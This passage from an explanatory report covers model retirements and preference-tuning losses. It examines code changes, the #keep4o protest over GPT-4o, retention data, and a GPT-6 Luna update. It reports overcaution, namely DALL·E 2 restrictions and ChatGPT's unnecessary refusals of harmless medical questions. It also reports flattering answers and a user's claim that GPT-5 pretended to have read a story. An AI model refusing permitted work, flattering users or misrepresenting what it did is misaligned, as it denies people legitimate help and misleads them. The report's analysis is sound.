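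Keeping an old model works only until its developer retires it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how programmers changed open-source software when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. The typical change added six lines of code to applications that only sent prompts and nearly 700 to applications with fine-tuned models, although Kim found only 62 of the latter. A customer who fine-tunes a model to recover a lost skill may therefore have to repeat much of the work when the developer retires that model.

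Changing the code may be easy, but few of these programmers switched providers. Of the 2,236 changes that named a new model, 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second one. These programmers had to change models because their old one was being withdrawn, so the figures don't show how they would react to a loss on one task. Many might not notice such a loss, since only 4.5% of all the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test in their descriptions. A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does.

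### Do people switch because of a lost task?

The best-documented case began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

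In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts over nine days of the protest. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, including complaints that GPT-5 was less creative, and 27% described an emotional attachment.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify a larger set of 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count under two reasons. Both studies covered only people who used the hashtag, so neither measures how common these views were among users in general.

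The case partly fits the adoption argument. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", and thousands of people campaigned to keep it. But many were defending a relationship or a style, not a skill that GPT-5 had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the movement as grief over the model's replacement rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

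By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI. This probably understates demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

Some individual accounts are closer to what the argument predicts. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, one user says GPT-4o noticed symbolism and irony in fiction, while GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. Another recommends switching back to an older model in the settings. These posts show that some users had complaints about a particular task and a way to switch, but a few posts can't show how many people switched.

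Complaints are also weak evidence that a model got worse. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, apparently because people had come to expect more.

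Usage records avoid this problem but don't show people's reasons. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of users in certain early groups for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active in the fifth month, a much larger share than in later groups. Some DeepSeek users left and then came back. The researchers think these models suited those users' work unusually well, but they had no access to the prompts or answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old versions of open models in use alongside newer ones. It suggests that customers may stay with a version they have already tested their prompts on, but its data cover only a single period and can't confirm this.

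None of these studies tests whether a measured loss from preference tuning leads customers to leave. An AI company could use its own records to check whether customers who mainly used the model for tasks where scores fell were more likely to leave after the update than similar customers who mainly used it for other tasks.

### Intended and unintended losses

Some losses are deliberate. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and became more widely used, though Leike warns that the products differed in other ways.

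Training should make a model refuse to help someone build a weapon, but it has gone too far if the model also refuses a harmless medical question. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that ChatGPT still needed work on unnecessary refusals. Either kind of refusal can drive a user to a competitor, so both are relevant to the adoption argument. But a developer should want to fix only the unnecessary refusals, so the two kinds are worth reporting separately.

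InstructGPT's losses on DROP and translation were almost certainly unintended. The team had tried to reduce them, and refusals are an unlikely explanation because the model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

A single update can have both kinds of effect. In October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), answers to a set of health questions became about 12% shorter. The model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on the harder health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. It is unclear whether preference tuning caused these losses. The update applied to the free plan and the low-cost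 Go plan, while subscribers to more expensive plans kept a different main model.
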